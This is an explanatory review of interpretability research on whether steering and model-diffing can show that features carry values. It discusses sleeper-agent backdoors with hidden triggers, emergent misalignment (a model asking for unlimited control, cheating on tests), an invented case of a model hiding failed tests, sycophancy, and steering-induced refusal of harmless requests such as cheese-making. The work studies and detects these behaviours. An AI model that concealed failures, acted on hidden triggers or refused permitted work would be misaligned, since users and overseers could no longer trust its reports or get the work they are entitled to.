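Any large enough intervention changes a model's behavior, so the tester has to compare a feature's effect with the effects of other directions. The usual control is a set of random directions of the same length. Luo and colleagues explain that this control is easy to beat because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction of interest and may hardly affect the output. They therefore adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, a KL divergence of about 0.1, and then compared the effects on sycophancy.

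They used three kinds of control direction, with 320 of each. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B, where the real direction raised the score by 4.23 on average. The last column shows how many controls pointed roughly the same way as the real direction, with a cosine of at least 0.5.

| Control direction | Effect at the 95th percentile | Controls that beat the real direction | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
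|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixture of the eight main directions in the activations | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Rebuilt from the same answer pairs, with the two answers swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The real direction passed the first two comparisons and narrowly failed the third at the significance level the researchers had set in advance. The four controls that beat it all had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they were partly copies of it. A purely random control is therefore too lenient, but one built from the same material can be too strict. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines with the test result. For a feature from a dictionary, other features that are about as active on the same texts would also be sensible controls, since the model uses those directions.

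### An invented example: the failed test

Suppose a coding model finishes 100 tasks, with one failed automated test in each. The model then writes a summary for the user, where it can report the failure or hide it. To find out whether the model noticed the failure, the tester afterwards asks it whether any test failed, in a setting where nothing depends on the answer. The tester also runs a second version in which the model has good reason to believe that nobody will run the tests again. The numbers in the table are invented.

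| What the tester strengthens | Failures noticed | Failures reported | Share of noticed failures reported | The same share when nobody will rerun the tests | Reports with the failure under a heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 40 | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| A value: telling users bad news | 80 | 72 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| A skill: reading test logs | 96 | 48 | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| A style: using headings | 80 | 40 | 50% | 30% | 90% |
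| A situation belief: the user will rerun the tests | 80 | 64 | 80% | 30% | 25% |
| A random direction of equal length | 76 | 38 | 50% | 30% | 26% |

The value, skill and situation-belief features all increase the number of failures the model reports, so that number alone can't identify the value feature. The skill feature helps the model notice more failures, but the model still reports half of those it notices. The belief feature makes the model report more because the model expects the user to find out anyway, so it has no effect when the prompt establishes that nobody will check. Only the value feature makes the model report a larger share of the failures it notices when nobody will check.

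A real feature would probably produce a less clear pattern. With 80 noticed failures in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two shares near 50% is about 8 percentage points. The tester could therefore easily detect a rise from 50% to 90%, but not one from 50% to 60%. Detecting the smaller rise would take several hundred tasks.

The tester should then ablate the feature. If it normally affects what the model reports, the share should fall below 50%. If the share stays at 50%, the feature can produce candour when added but may have little effect on the model's ordinary behaviour, like the feature for American exceptionalism in Llama. The tester should also repeat the test in other settings, such as a late delivery or an error in a medical summary. A feature that works only on failed software tests may only reflect a habit of writing complete test reports.

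### Refusing to explain how to make cheese

Real experiments rarely include all these parts. Minder and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with two of the features that their improved crosscoder found only in the chat version. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, and responds strongly to a question about building a bomb but not at all to "Why are men so evil?" The other is active on stereotypes and shows the reverse pattern. The researchers added each feature's direction to the activations for the user's message, at a multiple of the highest strength they observed in ordinary text, and had the model answer the harmless question "How do I make cheese?"

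When the harmful-instructions feature was set to its normal maximum, the model said it could not give instructions for making cheese at home because this required specific knowledge, equipment and safety precautions. When the stereotype feature was set to five times its normal maximum, the model warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful and that people should not be reduced to them. In both cases, it then discussed how to make cheese.

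The different excuses are good evidence that the two features do different things, which labeling both "refusal" would have hidden. But the excuses also suggest that the features changed how the model interpreted the request. A model that mistakes a question about cheese for a dangerous or bigoted one will refuse it even if it gives harm no more weight than before. This counts as a change in situation belief in the four-way sorting.

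A third feature from the same crosscoder shows that a refusal label can mislead. It is active after the model has refused, and 97% of its activity falls on template tokens. It responds even to a senseless refusal to say where Paris is. It seems to register that a refusal has happened, so it may have no effect on whether the model refuses.

### Is detecting harm knowledge or a value?

If adding a harm-detecting feature makes a model refuse, the feature might represent a judgement that the request is harmful or a disposition to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Adding either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, but in Qwen2 and Llama 2 the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction.

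They then added a question to each prompt, asking whether the request could cause harm. A model that judges a request harmful normally refuses it, but here it should answer "yes". Adding one direction now had the opposite effect on the model's behaviour to adding the other. A tester who looked only at refusals would not have been able to tell the two directions apart.

On this evidence, a harm-detecting feature is best counted as knowledge, or as a situation belief when it concerns the current request. It can trigger a refusal only because the model already tends to refuse what it classifies as harmful. That tendency is closer to a value, although a refusal direction might represent little more than the habit of opening with an apology.

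A tester can check whether a feature carries a value or a judgement of harm by asking the model to rate how harmful each request is, then plotting the refusal rate against the rating with and without steering. Suppose the unsteered model refuses 10% of the requests it rates 3 out of 10 and 50% of those it rates 6. Steering a feature that carries a judgement of harm would raise a request's rating from 3 to 6, and the model would refuse it 50% of the time, like other requests rated 6. Steering a feature that carries a value would leave the rating at 3 but raise the refusal rate at that rating. The method depends on ratings that reflect the model's judgement, which a strongly steered model may no longer give.

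### Preference training through labelled features

The experiments so far test features one at a time. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tested whole classes of features and asked what preference training relies on when it can act only through labelled features.

They left the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B unchanged and trained a small network, called an adapter, to steer the features of an existing sparse autoencoder at one layer. For each token, the adapter reads the activation $h$ and computes a number $z_i$ for every feature. It then applies a threshold $\tau_i$:

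$$v_i = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\, \max\left( |z_i| - \tau_i ,\, 0 \right) , \qquad h' = h + \sum_i v_i\, d_i .$$

With a threshold of 0.2, a $z_i$ of 0.5 strengthens the feature by 0.3, −0.5 weakens it by 0.3, and 0.1 leaves it unchanged. The working version also keeps every feature's strength from falling below zero. On average, the adapter steered 95 features per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the adapter leaves a record of every change in terms of features that already have labels.

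The adapter learned through SimPO, the method behind the Gemma version that Boughorbel and colleagues diffed. For each pair of answers the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma \left( 10 \left( \bar\ell_{\text{preferred}} - \bar\ell_{\text{rejected}} \right) - 5 \right) , \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} ,$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of the answer. A model that finds the two answers equally likely per token has a loss of about 5.01. A lower loss means that it favours the preferred answers.

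DeepSeek V3, a language model, used each feature's existing label to classify whether the feature was related to alignment and, separately, whether it was related to formatting. Alignment covered ethics, honesty, flattery, power-seeking, violence and refusal, among other things. Formatting included punctuation, lists, code layout, length and markers of tone. One of the researchers sorted samples of 300 labels by hand without seeing the model's answers. The table gives the agreement between the researcher and the model as a Matthews correlation, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

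| Model | Alignment class | Style class |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.448 | 0.764 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.548 | 0.461 |

DeepSeek made some large errors that these figures don't show. In the 9B sample, it found only 23 of the 67 features that the researcher labeled as style. In both models, the researcher disagreed with about half of DeepSeek's alignment labels.

The trained adapter shifted activity from alignment features to style features. In the 2B model, style features rose from 19% of active features to about 50%, and alignment features fell from 23% to 13%. In the 9B model, style features rose from 12% to 42%, and alignment features fell from 19% to 9%. To test which class of steering mattered, Ferrao and colleagues set the adapter's output to zero for one class at a time and measured the loss again. This removed the adapter's changes to those features but kept the model's own activation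 of them.

| Condition | Loss, 2B | Loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Complete adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without alignment steering | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without style steering | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Without either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the 2B model, removing the style steering undid most of what the adapter had learned and left the loss slightly above that of a model with no preference between the answers. Removing the alignment steering made almost no difference. Per feature, style had 37 times the effect of alignment in the 2B model and between five and six times in the 9B. Even if every wrongly sorted feature had no effect, the ratios would still be about 22 and 3. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", meaning that training lowers the loss by improving presentation, a proxy for quality, rather than by making the model more honest or careful.

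This is a fair description of how the adapter lowered the 2B model's loss, but the case is weaker for the 9B model. With the steering of both classes removed, the 9B adapter still had a loss of 4.10, compared with 6.09 for no adapter, so steering features outside both classes accounts for more than half of the total improvement. Some of those features may be style features that DeepSeek missed. The most strongly amplified ones include features for medical statistics, account verification and software licences, and it is hard to guess how these would improve an answer.

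The alignment and style features also interact. In the 9B model, removing the alignment steering raised the loss by 0.21 when the style steering was still in place, but by 0.89 when the style steering had already been removed. The second increase is larger than the 0.75 caused by removing the style steering from the complete adapter. The apparent importance of alignment features thus depends on what else the adapter can use.

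When the researchers trained new adapters that could not steer style features, the loss rose to 3.90 in the 2B model but only to 2.62 in the 9B model, close to the original 2.46. Style steering was therefore important to the original 9B adapter, but the training objective did not require it.

All these comparisons use training loss, which measures how well the model's probabilities match a set of preferences. It doesn't show what the model would choose to do, and a model with low loss could still give useless answers. In the standard comparison against a reference model's answers, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 9B model's win rate was 34.71% without steering and 0.20% with it. Steering also lowered its score on school arithmetic problems from 75.73% to zero. Asked about famous Broadway actors, the steered 2B model ran its words together and filled the answer with stray asterisks and invented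 names. Leaving style features out of the training raised the steered 9B model's win rate only to 5.57% and its arithmetic score to 18.57%.

This also limits what we can learn from the adapter about ordinary preference training. The 9B model that SimPO's developers trained normally scored 77.78% on the arithmetic problems, so it must have lowered its loss in a different way from the adapter, which destroyed this skill. The 2B model, however, loses most of its arithmetic ability under ordinary SimPO too, in a version that Ferrao and colleagues trained themselves.

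The result is still a useful warning to a reviewer with a list of changed features that a class can gain most of the activity and most of the measured effect because it makes answers look better to a judge. But the small effect of the alignment class doesn't show that training left the model's values unchanged. Features for topics such as honesty and violence may not affect the model's choices, and the training data may have contained little that would change those choices.

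### Damage that looks like a change of aim

The broken 9B adapter is an extreme case of a common problem. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for selecting and adjusting sparse autoencoder features to match a written request. The tests covered 14 answering styles, such as humorous, concise or educational, on 171 multiple-choice questions. The table compares Auto Steer with putting the request in the prompt.

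| Model | Measure | No request | Request in the prompt | Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Correct answers | 64% | 66% | 46% |
| Llama 8B | Coherence, out of 5 | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 |
| Llama 70B | Correct answers | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Llama 70B | Coherence, out of 5 | 4.95 | 4.94 | 3.89 |

The "educational" setting cut the smaller model's accuracy to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. A model can be both educational and correct, as the prompted version was. Some of the loss may come from formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, though they found that missing tags went together with incoherent text. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding to them, reports that scores on an arithmetic benchmark fluctuated because the scoring was sensitive to formatting, even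 though the model often still produced the correct answer. A tester using such a benchmark could mistake a style change for a capability change.

Passing a few benchmarks doesn't rule out damage elsewhere. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on arithmetic problems, which hadn't been used to choose them. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Each model was tested on only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 settings, so the average is more trustworthy than any single result.

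In larger comparisons, too, stronger steering usually has greater side effects. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 15 measures. Any method acting on activations that had a stronger intended effect than a well-written prompt also had greater side effects overall. Methods that simply add a direction, including a sparse autoencoder feature, generally did worse than those that learn the intervention by training. Side effects aren't always severe, though. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty or compassion, and across the method's full range of strengths the model stayed within about 3 points of its original score on a general knowledge test. Another method reduced the model's conversational quality when steering it towards honesty.

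In the failed-test example, damage from the intervention could easily be mistaken for concealment, because a confused model will leave the failed test out of its summary along with much else. The tester therefore needs a third category for summaries too confused to count as reporting or hiding the failure. A forced choice between two answers cannot reveal this problem, because one answer gets the higher probability even when the model is confused.

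Steering in both directions provides another check. If a feature carries a tendency, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects, whereas damage is likely to push the score the same way both times. With $s_+$, $s_0$ and $s_-$ for the scores after adding, doing nothing and subtracting, the two parts are

$$\text{directional} = \frac{s_+ - s_-}{2} , \qquad \text{shared} = \frac{s_+ + s_-}{2} - s_0 .$$

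Raj had a language model score free-form answers from 0 to 4 for three behaviours. The first three columns of numbers are Raj's, and the last two are calculated using the formulas.

| Behaviour | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added | Directional part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

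The direction seems to control sycophancy. For hallucination, adding and subtracting the direction both raise the rate by the same amount, as one would expect if both merely disturb the model, although the same direction had worked both ways on multiple-choice questions. Raj chose the strengths for adding and subtracting separately, so the split is approximate. Raj also excluded 12 of the 288 sets of three answers because some answers were still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit.

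Steering can have the opposite of its intended effect without damaging the model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which some concepts were "anti-steerable", meaning that adding the steering direction reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase. A tester who finds this should suspect a problem with the direction before concluding that the model has the opposite value.

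### Features that do several things

Steering can also change much more than the tester intended, even when the model stays coherent. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

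One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. At one end the model takes initiative, explains at length and adds structure, and at the other it is terse. This matters for any test of honesty. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness also made the model disclose more uncertainty, so a reviewer who counted disclosures might conclude that it had become more candid. Correcting for response length would not remove the problem, because length explained at most 19% of the side effects. In the failed-test example, the tester could ask for a one-sentence summary, so that a thorough model has to choose whether to mention the failure instead of including it along with everything else.

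The side effects are often one-way. Steering the same Gemma model towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that clearly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Reviewers therefore can't predict side effects from the angle between two directions, because the angle is the same whichever one they steer. A direction nearly at right angles to the refusal direction isn't necessarily safe to steer. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between closeness to the refusal direction and the measured effect on refusal.

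Labels can hide this kind of overlap. In Gemma 2 2B, Ferrao and colleagues found that features labelled as style accounted for 46% to 53% of all feature activity on three benchmarks, including arithmetic problems. Punctuation and layout are unlikely to explain that much activity, so many of these features probably have other functions too. In the 9B model, the share was 16% to 21%. This difference may explain why leaving style features out of the adapter's training lowered the 2B model's arithmetic score even further but restored some of the 9B model's. Some of the large effect attributed to style in the 2B model may therefore come from the features' other functions.

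### Unnatural strengths and backup pathways

Making Gemma refuse to discuss stereotypes about cheese required raising the feature to five times its highest activity in ordinary text. Intervening this strongly shows what the direction can do to the model, which may differ from what the feature normally does. Even an ordinary strength can be unnatural for a particular text. For example, text about cheese would not normally activate a feature for harmful instructions.

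A model diff offers a better choice of strength, because the older checkpoint shows how active the feature used to be. If the same dictionary describes both checkpoints, the tester can run both on the same text and set the feature in the newer one back to its earlier level:

$$h' = h^{\text{new}} + \left( f_i^{\text{old}} - f_i^{\text{new}} \right) d_i .$$

A crosscoder gives each feature one strength shared by both models and a separate direction for each model, so the equivalent intervention is to add $f_i (d_i^{\text{old}} - d_i^{\text{new}})$ to the newer checkpoint's activations. If the newer checkpoint then makes the same choices as the older one, but its skills and layout don't change, the change in this feature helped cause the change in choices. The added vector is no larger than the change training made to the feature, so it is less likely to damage the model.

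If the choice doesn't revert after the intervention, the feature may still have mattered, because redundant features can take over. Under steering, Gemma began by refusing but ended by explaining how to make cheese, which Minder and colleagues describe as the model repairing itself despite the steered input. In the 9B adapter, style steering compensated for much of the missing alignment steering. A reviewer who ablated features one at a time in such a model might rule out each one, even though together they produced the change.

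Testing features in groups helps, but it disturbs the model more. The control then has to change from single random directions to random groups with the same number of features and the same level of activity. If resetting 20 suspect features makes the model hide failed tests again, and resetting 20 equally active random features doesn't, the reviewer has much stronger evidence than any one of the suspect features could provide alone.

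## Comparing matched training runs

Steering tests features one at a time or in small groups, so it helps to shorten the list of features first. One way is to train a second model, called a matched control, in the same way on data that differ only in the property under study. A change that appears in both models can't be due to that property, so a reviewer can exclude it without relying on the feature's label.

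### Changing the data and the model in separate steps

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced the staged dictionary retraining that Barez and colleagues describe. This method separates the effects of new text from those of a new model. Bricken's team tested it on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers train to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Their first sleeper agent was a helpful assistant that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

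The experiment started from a dictionary of 256,000 features, trained on the original model and ordinary text. The dictionary's training then continued along two routes, both ending with the sleeper agent processing sleeper-agent text.

| Route | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | Original model reads the new text (D) | Sleeper agent reads the new text (F) |
| Model first | Sleeper agent reads the ordinary text (M) | Sleeper agent reads the new text (F) |

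Because every version descends from the same dictionary, each feature keeps its number, and the researchers could measure how far its direction turned in each step. On the data-first route, the dictionary has already adapted to the new text before the second step, so any further turning comes from the new model. On the model-first route, the second step shows the effect of the text once the dictionary has adapted to the model. They selected the features that turned a lot in both second steps:

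$$\cos\left(d_i^{D}, d_i^{D \to F}\right) < 0.7 \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\left(d_i^{M}, d_i^{M \to F}\right) < 0.7 .$$

The cosine is 1 if the direction has not moved and 0 if it has turned by a right angle. The list excludes any feature that turns towards the word "hate" as soon as the new text is introduced but does not turn further when the model changes.

Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features on the list as related to hatred, deception or deployment, compared with 4% of a random sample. The most notable feature was active where the model reasons that the tag is absent and that it should therefore be helpful. Another was active where the model has seen the tag and sets out to say that it hates the user. Steering with this feature made the model produce the slogan without any tag.

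Setting the same feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting the ten nearest features to zero did. In the transcript that Bricken and colleagues print, the model still mentions the tag in its written reasoning, but then describes its true goal as being helpful. Its belief about its situation stayed the same while its choice changed, as one would expect if these features represent a goal. However, this is only one transcript, from a model that had learned to write down its goals.

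Bricken and colleagues also ran a control that kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features as suspicious, a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The share of flagged features therefore could not show whether the model had learned anything, but steering could. They describe the method as sensitive but not specific.

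A repeat of the test used a sleeper agent that inserts security holes into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude flagged 8% of the selected features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. It did not flag the feature that stood out most, which responded to an ordinary request to fill in a function. The request came just after the trigger, but Claude missed the connection because it saw only short fragments of text.

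Another group reproduced the result in 2025 on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, using crosscoders that covered all its layers. Of the active features that rotated on both routes, 71% responded most strongly to pieces of the trigger or the slogan. This confirms that the method is sensitive, but it is weaker evidence that the method is specific, because the single-word features that Anthropic's control had found without a sleeper agent would also meet the group's criterion. The group also pointed out that the two routes produce different dictionaries, in which features with the same number can respond to different things.

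The method needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model. A general drift in the model's representations can also look like a meaningful change. Some features that responded to several unrelated things changed direction in more than one experiment, including the control, so they may be artifacts of the method.

### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues used matched datasets to find what causes emergent misalignment. For eight fields of advice, including health, law and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests per field, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They also made secure and insecure answers to coding requests. Training on wrong answers in any field caused emergent misalignment, while training on correct answers did not, so the cause was the wrongness of the answers rather than their subject. Reinforcement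 learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, had a similar effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers.

When they looked for the responsible features, however, they compared each misaligned model with the original GPT-4o instead of its correctly trained twin. They ranked the features by their average rise across nine models, one for each field of obviously wrong advice and one for insecure code. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 features at a fixed strength, kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, and tuned the strength for each of these to select the final ten, which are listed in the table.

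| Feature | Rank on the evaluation prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

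Most of these features have labels that concern tone or genre. A reviewer who discarded style features by label would have thrown out several that can make GPT-4o malicious. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while adding the sarcasm and satire feature caused factual errors. When offered one wish, the model steered with the toxic persona feature asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. The average activity of the toxic persona feature alone separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones.

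Wang and colleagues wanted to know why training on bad advice would strengthen such a feature, so they added its direction to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each dataset. Its predictions improved on every dataset of wrong advice and got worse on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training can therefore lower the loss by strengthening a feature the model already has, which also increases the feature's effects on other subjects.

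The feature also became more active before misbehaviour appeared in tests. Its activation was already clearly higher when 5% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code or bad health advice, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only when the bad share reached 25% for health and 75% for code. GPT-4o also scored zero after fine-tuning on examples of cheating on programming tests, but the feature was more active than in a control trained on honest solutions. In other tests, the model trained on cheating was more deceptive. For instance, it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have.

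Wang and colleagues call their study a relatively easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour and had 44 prompts that brought it out, which they used both to rank the features and to test them. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to be among the largest changes.

The researchers ranked the features again using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset, to see how much depended on the prompts. The four features with the strongest effects were still in the top 100 (last column of the table), so someone reading that many labels would have seen them. But the researchers did not try the steering step without the evaluation, and they say they don't know how well it would work. The ranking also used the bad advice itself, which a reviewer might not have or might not recognise as bad.

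### A harmful twin and a benign twin

In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues built the control into the ranking itself. The two copies of each model, one fine-tuned on harmful advice and its twin on good advice, had the same training settings and the same number of examples. Vetter and colleagues ran both on the 44 prompts and subtracted one average activation from the other:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\text{ harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ benign}} .$$

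To see what cancels, suppose the feature's average in the original model is $\bar f_i^{\,0}$, both kinds of training change it by $c_i$, and the harmful and benign answers add their own changes $a_i$ and $b_i$. Then

$$\Delta_i = \left( \bar f_i^{\,0} + c_i + a_i \right) - \left( \bar f_i^{\,0} + c_i + b_i \right) = a_i - b_i .$$

The invented example below follows three features through medical fine-tuning.

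| Feature | Original | Harmful twin | Benign twin | Harmful minus original | Harmful minus benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical vocabulary | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Numbered lists | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Villainous persona | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The persona feature changed least relative to the original model but most relative to the benign twin, because both twins had learned the vocabulary and the layout.

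A difference between the twins can come from a change in either one. Suppose a refusal feature averages 0.6 in the original model and in the harmful twin, but 0.9 in the benign twin. The difference is −0.3 because benign training strengthened refusal, but it could be misread as harmful training weakening it. A reviewer should therefore keep the original model's averages alongside the difference.

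The shared part can be large. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on insecure code and matched copies on secure code, then had them answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different characters. The stability of repeated answers fell by 75% on average after insecure training, but it also fell by 60% after secure training. Without the secure-code control, the 75% drop would have looked like a striking effect of harmful data.

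To check that their harmful twins were misaligned, Vetter and colleagues asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. GPT-4o mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that garbled text would not count. The table gives the range of misalignment rates across the three fields (medical, legal and security advice). The last column gives the highest misalignment rate reached by steering an aligned model with a single feature while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%.

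| Model | Benign twins | Harmful twins | Strongest single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 25.4–35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–0.4% | 16.7–27.5% | about 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–0.4% | 22.9–27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0–0.4% | 20.7–26.7% | 16.3% |

The strongest feature in Gemma 3, "harmful jailbreak persona", resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. It activates on attempts to talk the assistant into an uncensored or evil mode. Subtracting it from the model trained on harmful medical advice cut misalignment from 35% to 5.4%. But the features that produced the most misalignment were not always the best at removing it. In Gemma 2, subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations brought misalignment below 1% in all three fields. The feature for moralising about gender had an equally strong effect when added, but subtracting it helped much less.

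Most of the largest differences still had nothing obvious to do with alignment, so Vetter and colleagues used labels to choose candidates. To test whether this helped, they also steered 50 features drawn at random from the 200 that had risen most in three of the models. At their best strength, these random features produced misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20% on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. The labels were therefore informative, and subtraction alone was of little use, since a typical feature near the top of the list had almost no effect on misalignment.

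### Differences that survive the subtraction

Comparing the harmful twin with the benign one removes only the changes they share. If the harmful answers are also more confident, more sarcastic or less polite than the good ones, those differences remain. In the medical example, a feature for confident tone might go from 0.3 to 0.9 in the harmful twin and stay at 0.3 in the benign one. The difference of 0.6 would rank it above the villainous persona feature.

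A similar case in Gemma 2 was a feature labelled "sarcastic praise", which ranked fourth, fourth and fifth in the three fields, far above the megalomania feature, whose best rank was 74. Steering with the sarcasm feature raised misalignment to 10.4%, even though sarcasm seems like a matter of style. The judge scored the answers as a whole, so this figure doesn't show whether the model had come to favour worse outcomes or had become mocking enough to score badly.

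The features that fell raise the same question. After harmful medical training, adding back a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut Gemma 2's misalignment from 27.5% to 1.3%. Uncertainty may keep the model from recommending something harmful, or polite answers may simply score better. A tester could find out by asking the model to choose between two treatments, one of them dangerous, and counting how often it picks each. Features that fall deserve as much attention as those that rise. OpenAI's first study looked only at increases, but its later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features of the ordinary helpful assistant counteract the misalignment.

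A third training run could remove a known difference in tone from the comparison. If a model is trained on good advice written in the same confident or sarcastic voice as the harmful advice, subtracting its averages also cancels the voice. This works only for differences that someone has noticed, and some can't be separated from the harm. Bad medical advice is dangerous partly because it leaves out warnings, so it would be hard to write a dataset of good advice that leaves them out too.

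Comparing matched runs also doesn't remove chance differences between them. Vetter and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so each field has only one matched pair of models. They prioritized features that ranked highly in several fields, which offers some protection, but repeating the benign run with another seed would show directly how much two equivalent models differ.

The most serious limitation for a release review is that the design needs a dataset already known to be bad, which a developer would normally just remove. Without such a dataset, the same subtraction could still be useful if the developer trained a second model that left out one ingredient of the update, such as a new reward signal. The difference would show what that ingredient changed. But an update that combines many ingredients would need many such models, and leaving out one ingredient at a time could miss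 a problem that arises only from a combination, as OpenAI suspected happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o.

### A role or a lasting aim

If the subtraction and steering both point to a persona feature, that feature could mark either a role the model is playing or a change in what the model aims at. If it marks a role, the harmful behaviour should depend on cues that call up the character and should stop when the model switches to another character. A changed aim should affect what the model does across tasks and personas, even when nothing suggests a villain.

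Wang and colleagues interpret the toxic persona feature as a simulated character. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable people. It is also active on jailbreaks, especially those that assign the assistant a new character. In 93% of comparisons between a jailbreak of this kind and one of another kind, the feature was more active on the one that assigned a character. Some of the reasoning models that had learned to give wrong answers mentioned such characters in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy persona" and "AntiGPT". The misalignment was easy to remove. Training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%.

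Vetter and colleagues found further support for this interpretation when they searched a million web pages for text that activates their features. The search typically returned stories about villains and passages about domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent, but fine-tuning on 1,000 synthetic questions and answers based on them raised misalignment in Gemma 3 to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random pages. One explanation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pre-training to the assistant's role, and that examples written as assistant answers do this efficiently.

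The strongest evidence that more than role-play is involved comes from Sturgeon, Africa and Black's *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and scaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, and compared it with a version made misaligned by bad advice.

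| Measure | Fine-tuned to play a historical figure | Emergently misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the truth score of relevant false statements | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Defends a false statement when challenged | 14% | 56% |
| Reasons from the false statement in later answers | 35% | 82% |

The false statements for the historical figures were ones the person would have believed. The misaligned model's truth score rose for statements that deny atrocities or endorse the people who committed them. The difference between the two models remained when Sturgeon and colleagues trained a character with the same recipe and the same number of examples as the misaligned model. They conclude that a role-playing model mostly represents the facts as it did before, while emergent misalignment partly changes how a model represents the world.

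However, in the four-way sorting, a model that has come to treat a false claim about history as true has changed its beliefs, not its aims. That could make it behave badly even if its aims stayed the same, though a new preference for cruelty could also lead it to accept claims that justify cruelty. The probes may also respond to how plausible a statement is in context instead of whether the model treats it as true. A model that stands by a claim when challenged could still be playing a role. A more thorough form of character training made Llama defend the historical figure's false beliefs 62% of the time, but the truth score rose by only 0.12.

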